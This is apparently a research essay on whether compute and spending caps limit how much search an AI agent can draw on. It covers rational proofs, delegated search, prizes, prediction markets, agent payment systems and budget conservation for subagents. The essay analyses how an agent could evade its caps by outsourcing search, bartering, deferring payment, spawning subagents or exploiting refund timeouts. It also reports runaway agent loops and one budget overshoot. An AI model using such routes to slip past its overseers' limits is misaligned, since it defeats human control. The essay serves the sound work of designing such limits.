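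This method works for all such counting problems with one message from the prover. Azar and Micali showed that with many rounds, rational proofs reach exactly PSPACE, the same class as ordinary interactive proofs. Paying the prover therefore reduces the rounds and checking the agent needs, but it does not widen the range of questions the agent can settle when many rounds are allowed.

This scheme is weak because an honest answer earns little more than a bad one. A supplier that reports 0.50 without testing anything always receives 1.50, which is 95% of what an honest supplier receives on average. If it has many orders to fill, it can earn far more by guessing on all of them than by working on one. In *Outsourcing Computation*, Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019) observe that Azar and Micali's design assumes the prover can obtain the exact answer without effort.

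When effort is costly, the extra payment for the right answer has to exceed the cost of finding it. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) defines the utility gap as the amount a prover loses by giving a wrong answer, and notes that this gap grows in proportion to the payment. Suppose each test costs the supplier a tenth of a cent, so testing all million actions costs $1,000. The honest report earns 0.08 more than guessing 0.50, so the agent would have to multiply every payment by more than $12,500 to make the full count worthwhile.

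Even that would not stop the supplier from testing a random sample of 10,000 actions for $10. The sample's estimate would typically be off by about half a percentage point, which reduces the average payment by only 0.00004. To make the full count more profitable than the sample, the agent would have to multiply the payments by about $24 million. It could recover most of this through a fixed fee or deposit, because subtracting the same amount from every payment doesn't change the incentives, but few suppliers could afford a deposit that large. An agent looking for a good action rarely needs an exact count, though, and it can buy a rough one for much less.

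Kong and colleagues designed a payment rule that takes effort into account. The payer gives the same program to two helpers and pays both a modest fee if their answers match. If the answers differ, the payer questions both helpers about the records of their computations, pays a much larger sum to whichever one it finds to be right and pays the other nothing. Two helpers who agree to send the same made-up answer therefore each have a reason to break the agreement and do the work. When both behave rationally, the payer only has to compare two answers. Resolving a dispute takes longer, but the time grows only with the logarithm of the program's running time and memory. The fees have to cover two runs of the program and the record-keeping, and the incentives fail if the helpers can make a binding agreement to share the winnings.

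Payment does not remove every obstacle. In *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro prove that short rational proofs with a noticeable difference in reward are impossible for NP as a whole. Under cryptographic assumptions, they also give a practical scheme for polynomial-time computations in which the verifier's work grows only logarithmically and the verifier doesn't have to read the whole input.

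### Suppliers with interests of their own

In these schemes the supplier cares only about its fee, but a real supplier may also care which action the agent takes. For example, a consultancy might prefer a change to the delivery network that sends business to another of its clients.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, measured how much this can harm the buyer. In their model, a principal (here the AI agent) relies on a searcher (here the supplier) that draws n candidates independently from a distribution. Each candidate has a value x for the principal and a value y for the searcher. The searcher sees all n candidates and proposes one. The principal sees only the proposal, which it can accept or reject. Before the search starts, the principal announces a threshold and promises to accept any proposal whose x is above it. The searcher then proposes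 the acceptable candidate with the highest y.

Suppose the threshold θ is the median value of the best of n candidates, so the best candidate exceeds it half the time. The principal's expected value is then at least half of what it would have got by choosing freely among the same candidates, however badly the two sides' interests conflict.

The proof is short if values are continuous. With probability one half, at least one candidate is above θ and the principal gets at least θ, which contributes θ/2 to its average. For any single candidate, the chance that none of the others is above θ is at least one half, and in that case the searcher has to propose this candidate if it is above θ. The principal therefore also gets at least half of the candidates' total expected excess over θ. These two amounts add up to at least half the expected value of the best candidate. Kleinberg and Kleinberg took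 the argument from a 1984 result about a gambler who receives offers one at a time and has to accept or refuse each immediately.

The guaranteed fraction rises to 1 − 1/e (about 63%) if x and y are independent and continuous and the principal uses a slightly lower threshold. If the principal can also see the proposal's y, it can demand more from proposals that the searcher strongly prefers, and the fraction approaches 74.5% as n grows. Each fraction is the best possible under its assumptions.

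For example, suppose an action's leverage x follows the Pareto distribution used earlier and the supplier draws 10,000 candidates. The median leverage of the best candidate is then about 120. The table shows the average leverage the agent obtains, counting a rejected proposal as zero.

| Supplier's preferences | Agent accepts anything | Agent accepts only above 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the agent's | 177 | 135 |
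| Unrelated to the agent's | 2 | 120 |
| Opposite to the agent's | 1 | 107 |

The threshold makes most of the supplier's search useful to the agent, even if the supplier wants the agent to do as badly as possible. The agent evaluates one proposal, whereas it would average 18 with no supplier and a cap of 100 comparisons.

The guarantee depends on the principal knowing the distribution of x and the number of draws, which it needs to set the threshold. If the supplier secretly drew only 100 candidates, the chance that any of them was above 120 would be less than 1%. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how much effort went into the search matters more for the principal than knowing how much the searcher likes the proposal. The searcher must also prefer an accepted proposal to a rejected one, or it would propose nothing useful.

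A second version of the model includes the cost of searching. The principal and searcher both know the list of options and what each would be worth, but the searcher must incur a cost to find out which ones are feasible. The principal can again secure half of what its own best search would have yielded, after costs. If the searcher can examine only a limited number of options, the guarantee falls to about 32%. Kleinberg and Kleinberg subtract the searcher's costs from the principal's result because they regard those costs as waste.

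### Does judging a proposal use up the cap?

All of these results assume that the agent can recognise a good answer with little computation. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's principal sees x as soon as it sees the proposal, and trying a combination shows whether it opens the lock. Actions in the world usually come without proof that they will work. The consultancy's report, for example, recommends moving one departure by twenty minutes without showing that the change will work. The agent has to model the delivery network to find out, and the meter records that computation. A defender of caps can therefore argue that a cap limits what an agent can evaluate, even if it cannot limit what others generate for it.

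Formal proofs don't answer this objection. Woodcock and colleagues explain that verifiable computation checks whether the prover ran a given program correctly, not whether the program meets a higher-level specification. A consultancy could therefore prove that its simulation ranked the new departure time first out of several million changes without showing that real hauliers behave like the simulated ones.

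But evaluating one proposal takes far less work than evaluating millions. If the consultancy compared five million changes in its 5,000 processor-hours, each comparison took an average of 3.6 seconds. With the same software, the delivery agent could run more than 160 such comparisons in its daily ten minutes, so checking the one recommended change would use less than 1% of its allowance. A cap low enough to prevent that check would also prevent the agent from checking any comparable option of its own, leaving it unable to plan at all.

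The defender could reply that high-leverage proposals take longer to evaluate than ordinary ones because their effects spread further. This is plausible, but to serve its goal, the agent needs to know only whether deliveries improve. The change to the whole region's freight is a side effect, and working it out may take most of the computation. A tight cap might therefore lead the agent to check the benefit and ignore the side effects, which is the opposite of what the designer wanted.

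The agent may also act without checking. In the standard version of Weitzman's box problem, a searcher has to open a box before taking the prize. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* also covers versions in which the searcher may take a box unopened. Weitzman's own example shows how much this can help. Box A costs 15 to open and contains 55 or 100 with equal probability. Box B costs 20 to open and contains 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. If the searcher has to inspect before choosing, the best plan is to open B and then, if it is empty, open A. This yields 78 on average:

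0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × (77.5 − 15) − 20 = 78

If the searcher may take A unopened, it saves the 15 whenever B is empty, and the average rises to 90. For an agent, a proposal from a supplier with a good record is like box A. Its expected value is high enough that inspecting it isn't worth the resources, and a lower cap makes inspection even less attractive. A cap on evaluation limits the agent's actions only if something else requires the agent to evaluate each action before taking it.

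### Buying the evaluation as well

An agent that insists on evaluating proposals can still pay others to do most of the evaluation. The least reliable way is to question the supplier that made the proposal. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which a judge either questioned a single adviser or heard two debaters argue for opposing answers. Some judges were human and others were language models. They were less accurate with the single adviser than with the debaters when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

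Paying a rival to find mistakes works better and can leave the agent with very little to check. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) describes a market in which anyone may challenge an answer for a reward. Both sides pay a deposit, which they lose if they cheat. Suppose a supplier claims to have multiplied two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, which takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. A challenger names one entry it believes is wrong and lists the running totals that lead to the correct value. The supplier can defend itself only by pointing to a false step in that list. The judge then checks that step, which takes little more than one multiplication and one addition.

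This depends on someone being able and willing to examine each answer in full, which Jain and colleagues explicitly assume in one version of their scheme. An agent could meet this condition by hiring a second consultancy, and a meter that left out the first consultancy's work would leave out the second's too.

Some questions concern judgment or facts about the world, and no calculation can settle them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a form of debate designed for computations that include such questions. One AI system sets out its reasoning step by step and states the probability of each next result. A second system either accepts each step or stops the debate to dispute it. The verifier then settles only the disputed step, using an oracle that answers at random according to fixed probabilities and might represent human judgment. An agent could use such a debate to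 assess a plan far too complex for it to analyse alone, if it had a reliable source for the disputed step.

The usual guarantee for debate also requires one of the two systems to be truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) tries to avoid this assumption by using a single prover. It notes that earlier single-prover methods fail when the computation consults an oracle such as human judgment or the web. It gives new methods for oracles with a simple algebraic form and for robust computations, whose results stay the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong.

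Claims about high-leverage actions may often fail the test of robustness. The breakfast decides an election only because one voter is undecided and the count is very close. If either assumption is wrong, so is the prediction. Guaranteed evaluation may therefore be hardest to obtain for some of the actions that a cap is supposed to prevent. This is the best support that this research gives the evaluation argument, but it doesn't cover every such action, because some have large effects under a wide range of conditions.

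*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that also doesn't need a truthful prover. The verifier saves a snapshot of an AI prover, questions it, then returns it to the saved state and continues differently. The protocol is more efficient than earlier ones of its kind that don't assume a truthful prover, and it uses no cryptography. The paper tests it in a preliminary experiment on recognising handwritten digits. The verifier has to control the machine the prover runs on, so an agent could use the method on a model in its own virtual machine but not on a consultancy's staff.

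An agent can also try an action instead of evaluating it beforehand. If it moves the departure for one day and reads the next day's delivery times, it learns whether the change works. This takes a few seconds of processor time. But the trial affects the region's freight while it lasts, and some actions cannot be reversed.

A cap on computing can therefore limit evaluation only if the agent must use its own metered computation to judge each action, including its side effects, before taking or testing it. Otherwise, the agent can buy both the proposal and the assessment, limited mainly by price.

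## How much search can a fixed sum of money buy from people and markets?

If price is what limits the search an agent can buy, the natural repair is to cap its spending as well as its computation. The firm in the delivery example could allow its agent ten minutes of processor time a day and $1,000 a month for outside help. Whether this limits the search behind the agent's choices depends on how much searching each dollar sets off. The *multiplier* measures this:

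M = (cost of all the search that the agent's payment or offer induces) / (amount the agent pays)

The numerator includes failed searches and the work of people who tried and earned nothing, but excludes anything they would have done anyway. A $1,000 cap limits outside search to $1,000 worth if M cannot exceed 1, but allows $10,000 worth if M can reach 10.

Someone has to bear the cost of a search. Let P be what the agent pays, and let S be everything else the searchers gain from the work, such as fees from other buyers, subsidies or prestige valued in dollars. If the search costs more than P + S, the searchers make a loss L. If it costs less, they make a profit π. The cost is therefore P + S + L − π, and dividing by P gives

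M = 1 + (S + L − π)/P

So the multiplier exceeds 1 only if the searchers gain something from elsewhere or lose by taking part.

A spending cap can be too loose even when M is exactly 1, because computing is cheap. If a processor-hour costs five cents, $1,000 buys 20,000 processor-hours, enough for 20 million comparisons at the consultancy's 3.6 seconds each. The agent's own ten minutes of computing cost less than a cent and allow about 166 comparisons. A spending cap as strict as the computing cap would have to be below one cent a day, but an agent that books lorries needs to spend far more. The designer would have to set separate limits for money spent on finding actions and on carrying them out, although one invoice may cover both.

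### Hourly hire and bounties

An agent that hires a researcher for 20 hours at $50 an hour pays $1,000 whether or not the researcher finds anything. Each dollar buys about a dollar's worth of search (a multiplier of about 1), or slightly less if the fee includes a profit. If the researcher needs six minutes to assess each option, the money buys 200 assessments, so hiring people is a poor way to search a large number of options. An agent would hire them for their judgment, or for facts that no computer has.

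A *bounty* is a payment to the first person who delivers a result that meets a stated condition. The searchers bear the cost of failed attempts. Suppose an attempt costs $100 and one in ten succeeds. A searcher needs $1,000 per success to break even, the same average amount the agent would pay per success if it hired people by the attempt. Over many bounties, the multiplier is therefore still 1. But in nine bounties out of ten, the agent gets $100 of search and pays nothing.

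It therefore matters when the meter records a bounty. If it records only completed payments, an agent with $1,000 can post ten bounties of $1,000 at once. On average it will owe $1,000, but there is a 26% chance that two or more searchers succeed and the agent owes more than it has. If the meter instead deducts the full amount when the agent posts the bounty, and restores it if the offer lapses, the agent can post only one bounty at a time.

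Several people may also pursue the same bounty, and all but one will work for nothing. If they foresee this, they will join only while their chance of winning justifies the work, which keeps the average multiplier near 1. If they don't foresee it, their losses raise the multiplier.

### Prizes

The all-pay contest is the simplest model of a prize that goes to whoever does best. *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information* (2023) describes a two-player version. Each player chooses how much effort to make without seeing the other's choice, whoever makes the greater effort wins, and neither recovers their effort.

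Suppose two self-interested rivals can each spend any amount to compete for $1,000, which goes to whoever spends more. Neither can settle on a fixed figure, because if one were sure to spend $400, the other would spend $401 and win. In equilibrium, each spends a random amount, with every figure from nothing to $1,000 equally likely. Spending x dollars then wins with probability x/1,000, so it brings in x dollars on average. Since this equals the amount spent, neither rival can gain by changing strategy. Each spends $500 on average, so together they spend an average of $1,000, the full value of the prize. With n equal rivals, each spends $1,000/n on average and the total is the same.

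The average multiplier is again 1, and the losers bear the cost of failed search. But in a single contest, two rivals may together spend up to $2,000, and half the time they spend more than the prize.

*Search Contests* (2026) applies the idea to rivals who look for the best candidate. Each of N rivals draws candidates at a cost of c per draw and stops on finding one good enough to submit. The best submission wins W. Let a be the chance that a draw is good enough. A submission wins one time in N on average, so a draw brings in aW/N. The weakest acceptable candidate is certain to lose, since every rival submits something better. A rival who holds it must therefore expect nothing from further search either, or the threshold would be in the wrong place. This means that a draw brings in exactly what it costs, so aW/N = c and

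a = Nc/W

When N rivals compete for a prize W and each draw costs c, each rival makes W/(Nc) draws and spends W/N on average, so together they spend W. These amounts don't depend on the distribution of candidates, so a heavy tail changes what the winner finds but not how much the rivals search. With a $1,000 prize, five rivals and draws at $1 each, every rival stops at the first candidate in the top 0.5%. That takes 200 draws each on average, or 1,000 in all, and the agent has only five submissions to compare.

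Rivals often spend less in total than the prize is worth. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves this, under its assumptions, for expected total effort in a contest of several stages. A strong favourite also discourages others from spending. If winning is worth $3,000 to one rival and $1,000 to the other, the weaker one spends nothing two-thirds of the time, and their combined spending averages $667.

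*Success functions in large contests* (2024) gives a formula in which total spending by self-interested contestants exceeds the prize when the prize is large and costs rise with the square of effort. But the contestants would then lose money on average, and any of them could avoid the loss by making no effort. It is hard to see why they would continue unless they gained something besides the prize.

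Contestants for the Ansari X Prize apparently spent more in total than the prize was worth. It offered $10 million for a privately financed, reusable crewed spacecraft, and Mojave Aerospace Ventures won it in 2004. According to XPRIZE's *Mojave Aerospace Ventures Wins The Competition That Started It All*, 26 teams invested over $100 million, or at least ten dollars for each dollar of prize money. Scientific American gives the same total, though its figure may have come from XPRIZE.

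Scientific American says competitors invest much more than the foundation hands out because of the prestige of winning. Teams may also have hoped to build a business in private spaceflight. In the all-pay model, if winning is worth $100 million to each of several equal rivals, they will together spend about $100 million, even if little of that value is cash. Overconfidence could also raise spending, since 25 of the 26 teams received no prize money.

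A multiplier of ten is probably too high for search alone. The total includes building and flying spacecraft as well as comparing designs, and some teams might have spent part of it without the prize. An agent's anonymous $1,000 prize for a better delivery schedule would also attract less interest. Still, the case shows that a sponsor can prompt more effort than its own money would buy. With the Pareto distribution used earlier, ten times as much search would raise the average leverage of the best action found by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten.

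### Prediction markets

A prediction market lets people bet on an outcome, and its prices serve as estimates of probability. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, designed a market in which a sponsor pays for accurate estimates. The market shows a current probability for each possible outcome, and anyone may change these figures. When the true outcome is known, each trader receives

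b ln(probability the trader gave it) − b ln(probability it had before)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and b is a sum of money that the sponsor chooses. A trader who lowered the probability of the true outcome has to pay.

Suppose exactly one of eight candidate actions will work, each starts with a probability of one eighth, and b is $100. One trader raises the right action's probability to a quarter, the next raises it to a half, and the last raises it to one. Each trader doubles the probability and earns $100 × ln 2, or about $69, so the sponsor pays about $208 in total.

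For a given final estimate, the sponsor pays the same amount however many traders take part and whatever they spend on research. Each trader starts from the probability the previous trader left, so the terms in the middle cancel and only the first and last probabilities affect the total. With n equally likely candidates at the start, the sponsor pays at most b ln n, which is $208 when b is 100 and n is 8. If the final estimate for the right action is 60%, the sponsor pays $157.

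The maximum subsidy also grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, so a market can cover a long list for little money. Twenty yes-or-no choices define more than a million possible actions, and the maximum subsidy for a market covering all of them is $1,386. Hanson warns that updating the prices of so many combinations can require enormous computation in the worst case. If the market's operator does that computation, the agent's meter won't record it either.

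The forum post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* shows that a trader's expected profit from learning a fact is the subsidy parameter b times the information the fact gives about the outcome. With eight equally likely actions and a subsidy of $208, the complete answer is worth $208 to the first trader who finds it and nothing to the second. Traders who expect at least to break even will therefore spend no more on research, on average, than the sponsor pays them, so the multiplier is at most 1.

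Actual traders may not be so careful. Hanson observes that speculation in betting markets seems irrational for most participants, yet the markets forecast well. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the official sales forecast six times out of eight, and the Iowa Electronic Markets were more accurate than major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. If people trade because they enjoy it or overrate their knowledge, they may do research that the subsidy doesn't cover. They then pay for that research themselves, including any search that turns up nothing.

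A market of this kind compares actions that somebody has already listed, and it needs an outcome that people can observe. If the agent tries only one of the eight actions, nobody may learn whether another would have worked. The sponsor can cancel bets on actions the agent doesn't take, but traders then have little reason to investigate actions the agent seems unlikely to take.

### What agents could buy in 2026

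Agents can already pay people and other software directly, though little of what they buy seems to be leverage search.

The best-known marketplace where agents hire people is RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026. Software can browse profiles, post a task and release the payment from escrow when the worker supplies proof. Becher (2026) reported in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* that the site had more than 590,000 registered workers in March and, according to a co-founder, more than 5,500 completed jobs. That is less than one job for every hundred workers. Sign-ups have kept growing. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* gave the platform's figure as more than 776,000, and RentAHuman's homepage now advertises over 787,000 profiles but does not give a number of completed tasks.

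Counts of posted tasks are also easy to misread. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, retrieved the 303 bounties visible on 20 February, when the number shown on the homepage was 12,049. Those bounties offered 12,049 places for workers in total, so the homepage figure was probably the number of places. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and found that requesters or the platform had already cancelled 531. Two rival marketplaces were nearly empty.

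It is unclear how many requesters were agents. Of the 779 listings that YeckehZaare judged to be real tasks, 72 carried a label naming an agent or bot, and these came from only 20 displayed names. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of their 303 bounties arrived through channels meant for software, but a person can use those channels too, and a program can use the ordinary website.

The tasks are mostly errands and observations. Semafor mentions counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour, and an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver beer. These tasks carry out an action or supply a fact, while leverage search compares possible actions. Thirty of the 72 listings with an agent or bot label were research fieldwork, which is closer to leverage search because an agent could use the results to choose between plans.

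Workers in these markets also put in unpaid effort. The 303 bounties in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample had drawn 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 each. One of the researchers completed a small social-media task as a test, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. YeckehZaare points out that posted prices on such platforms omit the time workers spend finding tasks, vetting them and waiting. Most of this time goes into competing for work, so it adds little to the search an agent gets, but it means a payment record can be a poor guide to the effort behind a result.

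Payments between machines are far more numerous. The most widely used system is x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A program requests a resource, the server replies with a price, and the program repeats its request with a signed authorisation to pay. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites the analytics firm Chainalysis, which counted more than 138 million payments on the Base blockchain by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87% were for less than ten cents. An agent can use the system to buy current data, a security check on its code or help from a more capable model. Buying help from a more capable model could easily be outsourced search.

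The sums paid through x402 are small, and most of the payers may not be agents. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study by the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 settlements across three blockchains. Hodge removed payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months, appeared to come from agents. The true share could be higher, because the test would classify an agent that kept paying one service as an ordinary script.

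Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports that x402 handled $15.0 million in payments up to 21 April 2026, excluding identified test payments and wash trades, in which the same party is on both sides. The newer Machine Payments Protocol handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

In these systems, a developer can cap an agent's spending by putting a fixed sum in its wallet, because the agent cannot pay out more than the wallet holds. Dune, a data company, describes sessions in the Machine Payments Protocol that let an agent authorise a spending limit in advance and then make many small payments within it. But a cap on total spending also has to cover refills. In the Chainalysis figures that Grigera Naón reported, around 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days.

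### Does a spending cap hold?

There is a good argument that a cap on spending limits the work done by the whole chain of suppliers, without anyone having to trace that chain. A meter for processor time cannot do this. A supplier's prices have to cover its costs over time, including what it pays its own suppliers. If a consultancy rents computers, for example, its fee includes the rent, and the rent includes the cost of electricity.

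This argument applies to a supplier's customers as a group over a long period, but a cap limits one customer for a day or a month, and that customer may pay much less than the search costs.

Subsidies are the simplest reason. A new company may use its investors' money to attract customers. If it charges a fifth of what a search costs, M is 5. x402 itself includes a very small subsidy. An intermediary pays the blockchain's transaction fee, so the agent's payment does not reflect even the full cost of the transfer.

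Many buyers may also share the cost. Suppose the consultancy spends $80,000 on simulations because it expects to sell the report to 100 haulage firms at $1,000 each. If the delivery agent's order prompts the project, the agent pays $1,000 for a search that cost 80 times as much. The consultancy makes a profit, so it can keep charging this price indefinitely. Attributing the whole $80,000 to every buyer would count the same work 100 times, but attributing only $1,000 to each would understate how much search informed the agent's choice.

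Some people charge nothing for search. If a volunteer spends a weekend answering an agent's question on a forum, P is zero and M has no finite value. Even a spending cap of zero would permit this. Findings that are free to read raise a similar problem, though in that case the search took place before the agent was involved.

In other cases the agent does exchange money or its equivalent, but the meter doesn't record it. In a barter, the consultancy might run its simulations in return for the firm's delivery records. With deferred payment, it might accept a share of next year's savings, so this month's account shows nothing. Both gaps come from how the specification defines spending. It can count goods, data and services at their market value, and record a debt or promise at its full amount when the agent makes it. Delivery records are hard to value, but the firm at least knows that the agent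 handed them over.

An agent's own income also needs careful accounting. Suppose an agent starts with $100 and every dollar it spends on search returns $1.20. If it spends its whole balance ten times, it buys $2,596 worth of search, though its net spending never exceeds $100. A cap on the wallet's balance or on net losses would permit all of this, but a $100 cap on gross spending would stop the agent after the first round.

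The firm's own accounts contain everything needed to record a promise or a sale, but better bookkeeping cannot capture subsidies, shared costs and volunteers, because only the supplier knows what it spent on a search and who else contributed. A designer could require suppliers to disclose those costs, restrict the agent to suppliers that charge at least their full costs, or set the cap low enough to allow for an assumed multiplier. An allowance of $100 with a multiplier of at most 10 limits outside search to $1,000 worth, if the designer has good grounds for that limit. The Ansari prize is one reason to doubt that any such limit is safe for every kind of purchase.

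Even a well-chosen cap loosens over time if it stays fixed in dollars. When the cost of a comparison halves, the same sum buys twice as many comparisons.

### Why good findings can be hard to buy

A defender of spending caps might add that money doesn't readily buy leverage, because someone who discovers a high-leverage action may prefer to use it themselves. If acting on a discovery would earn the finder $50,000, an agent with $1,000 to spend will not get it. A spending cap therefore limits which findings the agent can buy, since the most valuable ones stay with their finders or go to richer bidders.

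This protection covers only actions the finder can carry out or sell to someone who can. The consultancy cannot move the firm's departure. It might profit indirectly, for example by renting warehouses along the routes freight will soon take, but only if the agent makes the change. It therefore has a reason to sell the finding cheaply or even give it away. A high-leverage action may also affect a whole region without earning anybody much money, and the finder then has little reason to keep it to itself.

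The economist Kenneth Arrow described the second obstacle in 1962. A buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth before seeing it, but has no need to pay once they have seen it. If a seller says only "I know a change that would halve your delivery times", the agent has little to judge by, but if the seller names the change, the agent can use it without paying.

Buyers and sellers have ways around this. The agent can hire a searcher before anything has been found, paying for the work and owning whatever results. It can agree to pay only if the action succeeds, or rely on a supplier's reputation. A seller can also reveal a finding in steps. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* covers models in which a searcher inspects an option in stages, paying at each stage to learn more, and may stop at any point. An agent could likewise pay a little for a summary before deciding whether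 to buy the full report. Software also has an option that people lack, because a neutral host could let a copy of the agent read the finding and report only whether to buy it, and the host could then delete the copy.

A subsidised prediction market avoids Arrow's problem in another way, because traders have to reveal what they know to profit from it. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* points out that the sponsor pays for prices everyone else can read too. A firm that wanted to keep a discovery from its competitors would object. This may not matter to an agent that only needs to know which action works, unless someone else acts first.

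The one remaining risk of hiring in advance is that the searcher keeps the best discovery and hands over the second best. In the Pareto example, the second-best of 10,000 candidates has an average leverage of about 89, half that of the best. This is still far more than the 18 the agent could expect from making 100 comparisons itself.

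## Can a budget follow work handed to subagents, tools and other AI services?

A cap on an agent's tokens or spending limits very little if the agent can start ten subagents and each receives a fresh allowance. The obvious repair is to take every subagent's allowance out of its parent's. Researchers call this rule *budget conservation*. Let B_A be the budget of agent A and c_A the amount that A uses itself. Then

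c_A + Σ B_child ≤ B_A

where the sum covers all of A's children, meaning its direct subagents. The inequality has to hold for each resource separately, so an agent can't make up a shortage of tokens with unspent money.

The rule compares one parent with its own children, but it limits the whole tree of subagents. Let T_A be the total used by A and every agent below it. The claim is that T_A never exceeds B_A. An agent without children uses only c_A, and its meter stops it at B_A, so the claim holds at the bottom of the tree. Now take a parent whose children all satisfy the claim:

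T_A = c_A + Σ T_child ≤ c_A + Σ B_child ≤ B_A

The first inequality holds because no child's total exceeds that child's budget, and the second is the conservation rule. The claim therefore holds for the parent too, and repeating the argument at each level extends it to the top of the tree.

The rule has to count the parent's own use. If a designer required only that the children's budgets add up to no more than the parent's, a parent with 100,000 tokens could allocate all of them to its children and still use 100,000 itself. If its children did the same, three levels of agents could use 300,000 in total.

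### Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) builds this rule into a working system. Its motivating case is a set of four research agents that a company deployed in late 2025. Two of them kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the company noticed only when it received a $47,000 bill.

A contract in Ye and Tan's system has seven parts: the inputs an agent receives, the outputs it must produce, the tools and skills it may use, its resource limits, its time limits, the criteria for success and the conditions that end the contract. The resource limits can cover tokens, calls to outside services, web searches, processor time and money. An agent that delegates work writes a smaller contract for each subagent, and the combined limits of these contracts must not exceed its own. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10–15% in reserve and returning whatever a finished subagent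 didn't use to a shared pool.

They ran four experiments.

| Task | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent writes code and another reviews it | 70 problems | 3,461 tokens on average with a contract, 34,606 without; 52.9% solved with a contract, 60.0% without |
| Three agents research a topic | 50 topics | No parent gave out more than its budget |
| An agent solves logic puzzles | 50 puzzles | 86% solved under a contract that allowed moderate reasoning, 70% under one that allowed no extended reasoning |
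| An agent drafts messages in a crisis | 24 scenarios | 23% fewer tokens with a contract, at similar quality |

The coding result shows that contracts can stop runaway loops. Even without a contract, the average run stayed below the 50,000-token cap, so the saving probably came mostly from stopping a few very long runs and from allowing three rounds of revision instead of six. The difference in problems solved was not statistically significant. The research experiment provides less evidence about agents, because a program that checks a sum before handing out budgets should get it right every time.

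One of those research runs also shows how a system can exceed its budget even when its agents' allowances add up correctly. In a group with a budget of 100,000 tokens, one agent had an allowance of 40,000 but used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. If the other two agents had used their full 60,000, the total would have reached 116,000. Ye and Tan explain that the monitor receives the token count for a language model call only after the call has finished, so it can block the next call but can't prevent an overshoot in the current one.

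Ye and Tan's survey of eight agent frameworks, published in January 2026, covered LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI, LlamaIndex, smolagents and products from OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All eight could limit the number of iterations and stop an agent after a set time. Seven had built-in token limits, and LangGraph had partial ones. They found no framework that enforced conservation when one agent delegated to another.

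### Checking a plan before it runs

Ye and Tan's monitor works while agents are running. In *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (May 2026), Talluri, Anne and colleagues check budgets before any language model runs. Their program goes through the planned tree of agents once and rejects the plan if the budgets don't fit. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of agents and links between them.

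Each budget covers six resources, not including money: iterations, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. In one worked example, a parent has 30 iterations, 100 tool calls and 500,000 tokens, and its three subagents together receive 30 iterations, 100 tool calls and 160,000 tokens. That total fits within the parent's budget, but under the full inequality the parent has no iterations left in which to use its remaining 340,000 tokens.

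The proof assumes that every tool call uses a fixed amount of each resource. This assumption rules out the overshoot that Ye and Tan observed. If the amounts vary at random, as they do with most language models, the guarantee covers only the average. Talluri and colleagues also sketch a limit on the chance of a large overrun. With 50 steps of at most 6,000 tokens each, the chance of exceeding the budget by t tokens is at most

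exp(−2t² / (50 × 6,000²))

For a budget of 100,000 tokens, this puts the chance of using double the budget at no more than about 1 in 67,000. It is much less helpful for small overruns, since it allows up to an 89% chance of going 10% over. A firm cap needs a stricter rule, such as refusing any call that could use more tokens than remain.

### How a refund can pay for a third payment

Returning unused budget to a parent creates another problem when messages go missing. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) gives an example in which a coordinator with two workers, A and B, may make two payments.

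1. The coordinator gives each worker the right to make one payment.
2. B makes its payment.
3. A sends a payment request, but the reply never arrives.
4. After a set time, the coordinator assumes that A has failed, takes back A's unused right and gives it to B.
5. B makes another payment.
6. A's original request, which was only slow, goes through.

The workers have now made three payments on a budget of two, although every allocation looked correct when the coordinator made it. Waiting longer before the refund doesn't solve the problem, because however long the coordinator waits, it can't distinguish a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late.

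The same fault could let an agent commission more search than its budget allows. If an order to a consultancy seems to have failed, the agent may take its money back and order from a competitor, and both firms may then run their simulations.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep charging for any action whose outcome is uncertain. Before an agent sends a request, the system sets aside the most that the action could cost and records the request under a permanent identifier. The request then goes to a gateway, a checkpoint between the agents and the outside world. From that point, the reserved amount can change status in only three ways:

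- A signed receipt confirms the action. The system charges the actual cost and returns the rest.
- The gateway blocks the request permanently and certifies that it never took effect. The system returns the whole amount.
- An administrator gives up on finding out what happened and writes the amount off, so nobody can ever spend it.

A timeout by itself changes nothing. Every unit of the budget always has exactly one status, which gives the equation

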